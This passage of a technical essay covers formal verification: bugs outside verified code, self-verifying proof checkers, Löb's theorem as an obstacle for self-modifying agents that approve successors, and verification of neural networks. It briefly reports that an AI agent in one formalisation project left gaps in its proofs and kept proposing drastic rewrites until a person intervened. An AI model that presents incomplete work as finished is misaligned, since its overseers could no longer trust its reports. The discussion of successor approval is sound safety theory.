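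Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof, but far fewer people have usually read a new controller's specification. Running more proof checkers cannot establish whether that specification is the right one.

### Verified programs with unverified parts

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study of C compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. This included CompCert, the compiler verified in Rocq, but its wrong-code errors came from a part that had no proof, and they found none in its verified optimisations. Another CompCert bug was in its model of the processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction's memory offset. CompCert could therefore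 emit an instruction with too large an offset, which the assembler then rejected.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages and must agree on shared data. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, for instance where a program sends messages over the network or saves its state to disk. The others were in specifications and in the tools that run the verification, one of which could report success when the prover had crashed. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

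In April 2026, three months before he reported the kernel bug, Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a newer program that compresses and decompresses files. He describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

He removed the theorems and documentation, so that the tester would not know the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent used *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but found two bugs outside it.

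One bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is then 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes but tries to read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

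The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no specification. The reader used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a small file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program, by contrast, first compares the stated size with the file's actual size.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing would not have excluded either bug, even if it had covered the whole program, because it concerns only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker can send any data. The clean result for the verified code is also weaker evidence for verification than it seems, because the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified code.

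The robot's chain of proofs leaves out the code that reads its sensors and drives its motors, just as the proofs of Fonseca's systems left out the network code. The *trusted base* is everything that a guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover. It includes the checker, the runtime and the model of the plant.

### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

Suppose an engineer believes that the tank's pump raises the level by 1 in each cycle, but the installed pump raises it by 20. If the controller reads 89 with the pump on, it leaves the pump running, and the level reaches 109 in a tank that holds 100. The proof that the level never exceeds 90 is still valid, because it is about the model. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) draws the same distinction for computer security, where the proof's premises do not include the assumption that the real machine behaves like the model.

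*Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports a controlled test of which errors a proof checker can detect. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into three models of games and into proofs about them. They compared a simple checker written in Python with a procedure based on Lean, with these results:

| Introduced error | Python checker | Lean procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs | found 12 of 12 | found 12 of 12 |
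| Differences between the Python and Lean versions of a model | found 0 of 3 | found 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bounds | found 0 of 3 | found 3 of 3 |
| Theorems that hold only vacuously | found 0 of 6 | found 6 of 6, through a separate audit |
| Wrong rules in the model | found none | found none |
| Theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model | found none | found none |

A theorem holds vacuously if, for example, no starting state satisfies its premises. Lean's kernel accepts such theorems because they are valid, so the researchers needed an additional audit to find them. Neither the kernel nor the audit could detect a wrong rule in the model, because that requires comparing the model with the game.

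A false statement is easier to catch than a true statement about the wrong pump, because a sound checker can accept a proof of the true statement but never of the false one. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports that three of its goals were false and had survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing ever more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

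## Checkers that verify themselves, and agents that approve successors

A proof checker is a program, so engineers can verify it like any other. They prove that it accepts a file only if the file contains a derivation in its theory T. This is a Π1 claim about a program and finite lists of formulas, and T is usually strong enough to prove it, so the checker can be used to verify its own code. To rely on what the checker accepts, engineers also need T to be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so they need a stronger theory to prove it. A proof of T's consistency in T itself would give no assurance, because an inconsistent T would prove it too.

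Some theories come close to proving their own consistency. PA proves the consistency of IΣ1, IΣ2 and every other fragment of PA with limited induction. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC similarly proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. ZFC cannot conclude from this that it is consistent, even though any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. To do so, it would have to infer that a statement is true from the fact that ZFC proves it, which it cannot do in general.

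### HOL Light in HOL Light

In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. He proved two theorems that avoid Gödel's obstacle in opposite ways:

- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL without any extra axiom proves that HOL minus its axiom of infinity is consistent.

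Both proofs construct a model. Without the axiom of infinity, HOL's basic types can have one and two elements, so every type built from them is finite, and they all fit together inside any infinite set. With the axiom, the model has to contain all the types HOL builds from the natural numbers. HOL can't prove that a large enough set exists, so Harrison adds an axiom asserting that one does. ZF proves this axiom, so anyone who accepts ordinary set theory can accept it.

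The theorem about the weaker logic is useful because it excludes the kind of bug that kernels usually have. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems concerned the renaming of variables. For example, a function might accept a truth value x and return another variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. If the kernel replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming either variable, the two variables become one, and a constant function becomes one that returns its input. Such a mistake leads to a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity, so a consistency proof for the weaker logic is enough to exclude it.

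A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought a bug that nobody had seen elsewhere was unlikely to appear in just this proof. One can also export the proof to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code, and check it there. Harrison's model left out the rules for definitions and some details of OCaml, the language the kernel is written in. For example, OCaml then allowed programs to change strings after creating them, which weakened the protection of finished theorems.

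In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and proved that a kernel written in CakeML, the language of the robot's sandbox, follows the rules of the logic. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues extended this work to Candle, a complete clone of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 has nearly the same logic as Candle, so the soundness proof must assume a large enough universe of sets, much as Harrison's did.

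### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation describes Milawa, which has a logic similar to ACL2's. Milawa's core checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs long, so Davis wrote ten more checkers, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before. Milawa switches to a new checker only after the current one has proved that every formula the new one accepts also has a proof in small steps.

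Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa proves only that a formula with one kind of proof also has another kind, not that its theorems are true or that its logic is consistent. That claim is Π2, so relying on it requires Milawa's logic to be Σ1-sound. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that the logic is sound and that Milawa implements it correctly down to the machine code. They needed no extra axiom because HOL is sufficiently stronger than Milawa's logic.

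### Rocq and Lean

The kernels of Rocq and Lean often have to simplify two expressions to check whether they are equal, and the check never finishes if the simplification doesn't. A type theory is *normalising* if simplification always reaches an expression that cannot be simplified further. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) explains how consistency can follow from normalisation. If every proof simplifies to a fully simplified proof of the same proposition, and no fully simplified proof proves False, then no proof can prove False.

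Rocq therefore cannot be expected to prove that its own theory is normalising. MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq), a project to verify a checker for Rocq in Rocq, assumes normalisation as an axiom. As Carneiro points out, it also takes for granted Rocq's test that recursive functions terminate, which has been a source of bugs. Under these assumptions, its checker accepts exactly the well-typed expressions in the part of Rocq it covers. In December 2024 Carneiro reported that the checker could not yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacked two features the library uses.

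The assumption that simplification always ends would be false for Lean. In 2020, Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed an expression whose simplification goes on forever, and it works in Lean's theory. Lean4lean, Carneiro's checker for Lean written in Lean, therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. This limit is enough to check all of Mathlib, and it makes termination easy to prove, as fixed limits do for loops in flight software.

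Lean4lean also can't accept every well-typed expression. Broekhoff shows how to write two expressions that, under a false hypothesis, are definitionally equal in Lean if and only if a given Turing machine halts. No program can decide in every case whether such expressions are equal. One can still prove that lean4lean accepts only well-typed expressions.

In January 2025 lean4lean was a working checker without a correctness proof. By 2026 Carneiro had verified its main functions, assuming the list of existing definitions stays fixed. The code that adds definitions is still unverified, and so are the rules for inductive types, where the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was. The proof also relies on the conjecture that an expression cannot have two different types. Carneiro thought he had proved this in 2019, but his argument had an error. His proof that Lean is consistent relative to set theory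 can avoid the conjecture, but nobody had formalised that proof by January 2026, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

The verification is unfinished, but it has already exposed a bug in Lean. One step could not be proved because a fixed-width integer could overflow, and Lean would then treat an expression that contained a variable as if it contained none. Carneiro used the bug to derive a contradiction, and Lean's developers fixed it.

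| Checker | What people have proved | Where they proved it | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (2006) | The rules of the kernel are consistent. | HOL Light | It assumes a large set or drops the axiom of infinity, and leaves out definitions. |
| Milawa | Each level accepts only what the core could prove, and the core is sound. | Milawa for the levels, HOL4 for soundness | It assumes that HOL is sound and that the processor follows its model. |
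| Candle | Every theorem that the machine code outputs is valid. | HOL4 | It assumes a universe of sets and a model of the processor. |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed expressions. | Rocq | It assumes normalisation and the termination test, and leaves out some features. |
| Lean4lean | The main functions follow Lean's typing rules. | Lean | It assumes unique types, and leaves out inductive types and new definitions. |

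### A controller that replaces its own software

Suppose now that the tank's controller can write new software for itself, and installs it only after proving in T that the tank will never overflow. The new version takes any action a only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(a), the claim that a never leads to an overflow. It may be much better than the old version at finding actions and proofs, so the old version cannot list its future actions in advance. It has to reason in general terms:

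1. The new version takes action a only after finding a proof of Safe(a) in T.
2. So if it takes action a, T proves Safe(a).
3. If T proves Safe(a), then a is safe.
4. So every action that the new version takes is safe.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the new version's code. Step 3 looks harmless, since the old version acts on proofs in T all the time. But the old version has to prove step 3 in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. *Löb's theorem* applies to the same theories as Gödel's second theorem:

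If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

The old version can therefore prove step 3 only for actions that it can already prove safe without that step. If it could prove step 3 for all actions, T would prove every action safe, including running the pump when the tank is full.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T does not prove A. Then T + "not A" is consistent. If T proved "if T proves A, then A", then T + "not A" would prove that T does not prove A. This is equivalent to the consistency of T + "not A", so T + "not A" would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Conversely, if A is 0 = 1, then "if T proves A, then A" means that T is consistent, so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second theorem.

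Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent *tiles* if it approves successors similar to itself, and they call an agent's inability to trust such successors through proof the *Löbian obstacle*.

The obstacle also arises outside formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that can form sentences about their own beliefs. Löb's theorem applies to such an agent if the agent believes everything its logic proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, contain these three principles and add that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then makes them inconsistent, so they prove every statement. KD45, a common logic of belief, has the weaker principle that the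 agent never believes a contradiction, but it becomes inconsistent too. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### A chain of three successors

Safety claims are Π1, and a consistent theory proves only true Π1 claims. To trust a successor that uses T, the controller therefore needs only one axiom beyond T, namely "T is consistent". One can build a chain of theories this way:

- T₀ is PA.
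- T₁ is T₀ + "T₀ is consistent".
- T₂ is T₁ + "T₁ is consistent".
- T₃ is T₂ + "T₂ is consistent".

Suppose the original controller uses T₃ and its first successor uses T₂. The successor acts only on proofs in T₂, and T₃ proves that every Π1 theorem of T₂ is true, so the original can prove that these actions are safe. The successor may also install software of its own, but only if it has a proof in T₂ that the tank will stay safe, so the same argument applies.

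| Controller | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in the chain that its successor can use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ (PA) |
| Third successor | T₀ (PA) | none |

The third successor can still verify the tank's ordinary cycle, which needs only a few linear facts. But it cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or a copy whose only change is a faster search for proofs. It could approve a successor that uses IΣ1, and the chain could continue downwards until the theories were too weak to be useful. Each replacement also shrinks the set of programs the controller can verify. For example, the second successor can prove that a search for a contradiction in PA never ends, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom, but the third successor cannot.

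A stronger starting theory allows a longer chain. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. A controller that uses T_ω can choose any n and approve a successor that uses Tₙ. That successor allows exactly n more replacements. Like the waiting loop with the measure ω·x + y, such a chain always ends, but nobody can bound its length before the controller chooses n.

### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe chains of theories that never end. In a simplified version, Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom: "if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The definition is circular, but Gödel's methods make it legitimate. If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can prove the condition by a finite calculation, and therefore prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A controller that uses Tₙ can then approve one that uses Tₙ₊₁, and this can go on forever.

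If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are also consistent. However, none of them can prove that the condition will hold at every later step, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The chain also depends on a statement about set theory that is unrelated to the controller's task.

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets every version use one and the same theory. Call it K. It consists of PA, a new constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number, and the following axiom for every formula φ:

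if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The value of κ can be any natural number. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then so do all theorems of K, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

Suppose each version lasts for one cycle and installs its successor only if K proves that the tank will be safe for κ cycles from then on. The current version can rely on its successor to follow this rule. By the new axiom, the tank is safe for at least κ − 1 cycles after the successor acts. Adding the current cycle, which the current version can check directly, gives κ cycles. So the current version also satisfies the rule, and the same argument works for every version.

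The drawback is that K cannot prove that κ is not 0, so no version can prove that the tank is safe for even one cycle under this rule. A person who sees that κ can be any number can conclude that the tank is safe forever, but that conclusion requires a stronger theory than K.

### Reflection in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed a similar method for HOL4, which they call *model polymorphism*. They started with a tool that uses a copy of HOL, formalised inside HOL, to justify the step from "φ is provable in HOL" to φ. Harrison's consistency proof needed only some model of the inner copy, but inferring φ requires a model in which φ means the same as it does in the outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a "large enough" type, which they compared to an inaccessible cardinal.

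For repeated replacements they assume a hierarchy of such cardinals. The theorems leave open how many cardinals remain, as K does with κ, and each replacement uses one up. The method works in an existing proof assistant, but a controller that uses it needs axioms far stronger than HOL's, even if PA or a weaker theory could verify everything the controller does to the tank.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

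In a 2001 paper on self-verifying axiom systems, Dan Willard described consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They are too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which do not produce numbers larger than their inputs. The theories can describe multiplication, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument codes formulas as numbers and combines them into much larger numbers, whose existence these theories cannot prove.

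One can still add a suitable translation of every Π1 theorem of PA to such a theory, but the theory cannot prove that a routine which squares its input always returns a result. Willard's theories with addition also prove their own consistency only for a restricted kind of proof, which may not use lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, a theory must give up even the claim that every number has a next one. A successor agent would therefore at least have to write its proofs without lemmas, which can make them enormously longer.

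### Putting a task off forever

A controller that treats every proof by a later version as reliable can fail at liveness goals, as Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014. Suppose a drain valve must open at some time, with no deadline. The controller can leave the valve closed if it proves that its successor will make sure the valve opens. The successor follows the same rule, so it either opens the valve or has a proof that the valve will open later. Because the controller trusts any such proof, it concludes that the valve will open in either case and does nothing. Every successor can reason the same way, in which case the valve never opens.

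Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. A fixed deadline removes it, because the last version before the deadline has no successor that could do the task in time.

In a later paper, they used the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a successor whose decisions one cannot predict in detail. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of such reasoning.

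### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues replaced provability with probability in 2013. They proved that one can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that the system is nearly accurate about itself. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. This holds however close a and b are, but the system does not always assign probability 1 to a statement of the exact value. The proof gives no algorithm for computing the probabilities, and Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox can return in this setting.

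*Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own later probabilities. But it does so only in the limit, and there is no useful bound on when the trust becomes justified, so it offers an engineer no guarantee for any particular replacement.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. Suppose such a program learns that there is an argument for a large value of X, but does not see the argument. If the program trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X. The paper describes this kind of self-trust as plausible, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. The estimates would remain open to revision, so they could support a decision to install new software but could not replace a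 safety proof.

### Verifying updates from outside

Ordinary control software avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not approve its own updates. Engineers verify a new version in Isabelle/HOL or Lean, and the controller only has to confirm that the update comes from them. Even if the tank's controller chose its actions by proofs in PA, the engineers could use a single proof in HOL to show that every action it takes is safe, because HOL proves that PA is consistent. They would still rely on the consistency of HOL, but they already do so for every other proof they check there.

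The stronger theory need not be on site all the time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, for instance by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In the tank, a small permanent program could drive the pump and carry out an action only after checking a proof that it is safe. New versions would replace only the software that searches for actions and proofs. To approve a new version, the controller would have to prove only that the version cannot alter the permanent program, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't prevent it from proving this kind of claim about code. The robot's sandbox already protects an unverified controller in much the same way. However, the permanent program can adopt a better theory or a corrected specification only if someone outside the system changes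 it.

This solution fails when the permanent program must change too and nobody outside can verify the change in time. A spacecraft might lose contact with Earth, or a system might rewrite itself faster than people can review the proofs. It also fails if the outside verifier is an AI system that the same process keeps replacing. Each new verifier then needs approval, and if the current verifier approves it by proof, the new one again has to use a weaker theory or one of the methods above, despite its drawbacks.

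Today's self-rewriting systems do not use proofs to approve their changes. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, is about agents that edit their own code and mostly keep the versions that score best on programming tests. The paper reports that a version's score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself further, so it proposes a measure based on the version's descendants. Löb's theorem does not limit such agents, because they install a successor without proving anything about it.

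## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Training a neural network also produces a program without a proof. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called *weights*, until its outputs on a set of examples are good enough, but this doesn't guarantee good outputs on other inputs. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function, and one can try to prove that it has a certain property for every input. Such proofs need only weak axioms, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation.

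A network consists of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the result. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU is *on* when its input is positive, *off* when its input is negative, and can be described as either when its input is exactly 0.

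### Two units and four patterns

Suppose the tank gets a pump with variable speed, and a small network controls it. The input e is the distance between the water level and a target above it, and the output is the amount of water that the pump should add in the next cycle:

N(e) = 2·ReLU(e) − 2·ReLU(e − 1)

The pump can add at most 2 units per cycle and can't run backwards, so N(e) should lie between 0 and 2 for every real number e. Each of the two units is either on or off, which gives four patterns:

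| First unit | Second unit | What this implies about e | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | e ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ e ≤ 1 | 2e, which lies between 0 and 2 |
| on | on | e ≥ 1 | 2e − 2(e − 1) = 2 |
| off | on | e ≤ 0 and e ≥ 1, which is impossible | none |

This proves the claim. A computer can do the same for a larger network by giving each value a name and searching for a counterexample. In this example, f is ReLU(e), g is ReLU(e − 1), and the output is y = 2f − 2g. A counterexample would have y < 0 or y > 2. Each ReLU must satisfy one of two sets of linear constraints. For the first unit, either e ≥ 0 and f = e, or e ≤ 0 and f = 0. Choosing one set for every unit leaves only linear equations and inequalities. The *simplex algorithm*, a standard method for such systems, either finds a solution or establishes that there is none.

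This proof uses only axioms about the order and addition of real numbers and their multiplication by fixed fractions. These axioms belong to Tarski's theory of the reals, which is complete and decidable. They also suffice for any ReLU network with rational weights, however large, if the claim about its inputs and outputs can be expressed as linear inequalities. Every true claim of this kind therefore has a proof, so Gödel's incompleteness theorems are no obstacle.

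Nobody can write inequalities that describe which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so for image classifiers people usually verify *local robustness* instead. They take one picture and prove that the network's label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most some small amount.

### Why larger networks are hard

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ on/off patterns. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding counterexamples in every network would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

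Katz and colleagues proved this by translating a problem called 3-SAT into networks. It asks whether one can choose truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". One can make such a translation with a single layer of ReLUs. Let inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1 stand for the truth values. For the example clause, add the term

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

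If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Adding a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a rules out fractions, because this expression is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs encode a solution. The output is therefore always positive if and only if the clauses have no solution.

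Stronger axioms probably wouldn't remove this difficulty. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow pointed out that if some proof system had reasonably short proofs for every list of clauses that has no solution, the class NP would equal its counterpart coNP. Most experts doubt that the two are equal. If those experts are right, some safe networks have no short safety proof in any theory, including ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

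### Bounds first, patterns only when necessary

Verifiers try to avoid going through the patterns by computing limits for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose the sensor keeps e between −1 and 3. Then the first unit's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so N(e) lies between 2·0 − 2·2 = −4 and 2·3 − 2·0 = 6. These limits are correct but too wide to prove the claim. They allow the first unit to be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum, which can't happen because both depend on e.

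One gets better limits by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For e between −1 and 3,

- ReLU(e) is at most ¾(e + 1) and at least p·e, for any slope p from 0 to 1.
- ReLU(e − 1) is at most ½(e + 1) and at least q·(e − 1), for any slope q from 0 to 1.

With q = ¾, the upper limit for N(e) is 2·¾(e + 1) − 2·¾(e − 1) = 3. With p = ½, the lower limit is 2·½e − 2·½(e + 1) = −1. The terms with e cancel because this method, called *linear bound propagation*, writes the bounds on both units in terms of e. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically and runs the calculations on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it and its competitors.

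The limits −1 and 3 still don't prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If the second unit is on, then e is at least 1, so the first unit is on too and the output is exactly 2. If the second unit is off, then e is at most 1, so ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 1 and the output between 0 and 2. One split is enough here, but the general method, called *branch and bound*, keeps splitting the cases whose limits are too wide to prove the claim and drops the rest. In the worst case the verifier has to go through all 2ⁿ on/off patterns, but often a few splits narrow the limits enough to determine whether the remaining units are on or off.

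### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

In 2017, the dedicated tools that Katz and colleagues knew of could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their own verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

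They tested it on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. An early prototype replaced the lookup table with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs, such as speeds and directions, and scores each of five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisory "clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course. The table lists some of the claims they checked.

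| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. | true for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | true for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions). | true for all 42 networks tested |
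| If the vertical distance is large, the network never advises a strong turn. | no answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical distance is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | false for the one network tested |

The proofs of the first claim took about 110 hours in total and needed 1.5 million splits. The engineers decided that the failures of the second claim were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The counterexample to the last claim confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

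Reluplex took much longer on larger input regions. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same if no input value changes by more than 0.01. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. These proofs cover every real-valued input in the region, whereas the comparison with the ACAS X table covered only the stored points. But they concern single advisories and don't establish that aircraft following them will avoid each other.

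The same 45 networks are now a benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. In 2017 a proof of the first claim took more than two and a half hours per network on average. In 2026 the time limits for the 186 ACAS Xu problems averaged less than two minutes. The competition had 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 problems altogether. Some of them show the range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Task | Weights and constants | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
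|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | image recognition | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | image recognition | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| cGAN | image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 | image recognition | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

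The number of weights is only one source of difficulty. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, so a verifier can split the ranges of those inputs instead of splitting on units.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2025 its developers had added a way to discard parts of the input region early. They reported that this cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify a controller's stability. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write over two months.

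On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so the top tool may have left many problems unsolved. For example, a tool could score 100 on VGGNet16 by solving 5 of the 18 problems if no other tool solved more. A tool earns nothing for a problem that exceeds its time limit, and the problem stays unresolved. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

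Some answers in the competition aren't proofs. SobolBox, which came twelfth of the 13 tools, samples a network's outputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the claim holds. NNV, which came fifth, can use a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The rules discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

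### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Two common ones are the *sigmoid*, σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both involve the exponential function, so Tarski's theory can't express claims about these networks directly.

Alex Wilkie's work in the 1990s implies that the exponential function, unlike sine, can't be used to define the integers, so the proof that the theory with sine is undecidable doesn't apply to the theory with the exponential function. But nobody knows whether that theory is decidable, a question Tarski raised in the 1950s. Wilkie and Angus Macintyre proved that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open claim in number theory, is true.

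*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects Tarski's question to networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm that can verify all such networks exists if and only if Tarski's theory with the exponential function is decidable.

One direction is straightforward because an equation y = σ(x) in a claim about a network can be rewritten as (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), and the other activation functions can be translated similarly. A method that decides the theory therefore also decides the claim.

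The other direction is harder, because a network multiplies values only by fixed weights, while the theory can multiply any two variables. Isac and colleagues used an identity that holds for x between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

The inverse functions can be rewritten in terms of σ, because "a = σ⁻¹(x)" means the same as "x = σ(a)". NLReLU supplies ln(1 + x), so claims about networks can express logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since for positive numbers c = a·b means the same as ln c = ln a + ln b. They also give the exponential function, since y = exp(x) means that x = ln y. However, a question about a network concerns only whether some input exists, while a formula of the theory can alternate between "for all" and "there is". Isac and colleagues dealt with this difference by using another result by Macintyre and Wilkie.

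This direction depends on NLReLU, and the paper leaves open whether sigmoid and tanh are enough without it. The problem is known to be decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

In practice, verifiers enclose a sigmoid between straight lines, as they do a ReLU. This works when a claim holds by some margin, because splitting the input range finely enough brings the lines close enough to the curve. If the answer may be off by a fixed small margin, the problem is NP-complete and therefore decidable. Tarski's question matters for claims without any margin, such as that an output never exceeds a value it reaches.

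### When the computer rounds

The proof about N covers every real number e, but the processor that runs N has to round. The common 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but between there and 2²⁵ only the even ones. Let e be 16,777,218. Then e − 1 is 16,777,217, which the processor rounds to 16,777,216. The output is

2 × 16,777,218 − 2 × 16,777,216 = 4,

twice the limit that we proved. No tank has a shortfall this large. For e between −1 and 3, rounding never takes this network's output outside the range from 0 to 2. But this takes an extra argument, which the proof about real numbers doesn't contain.

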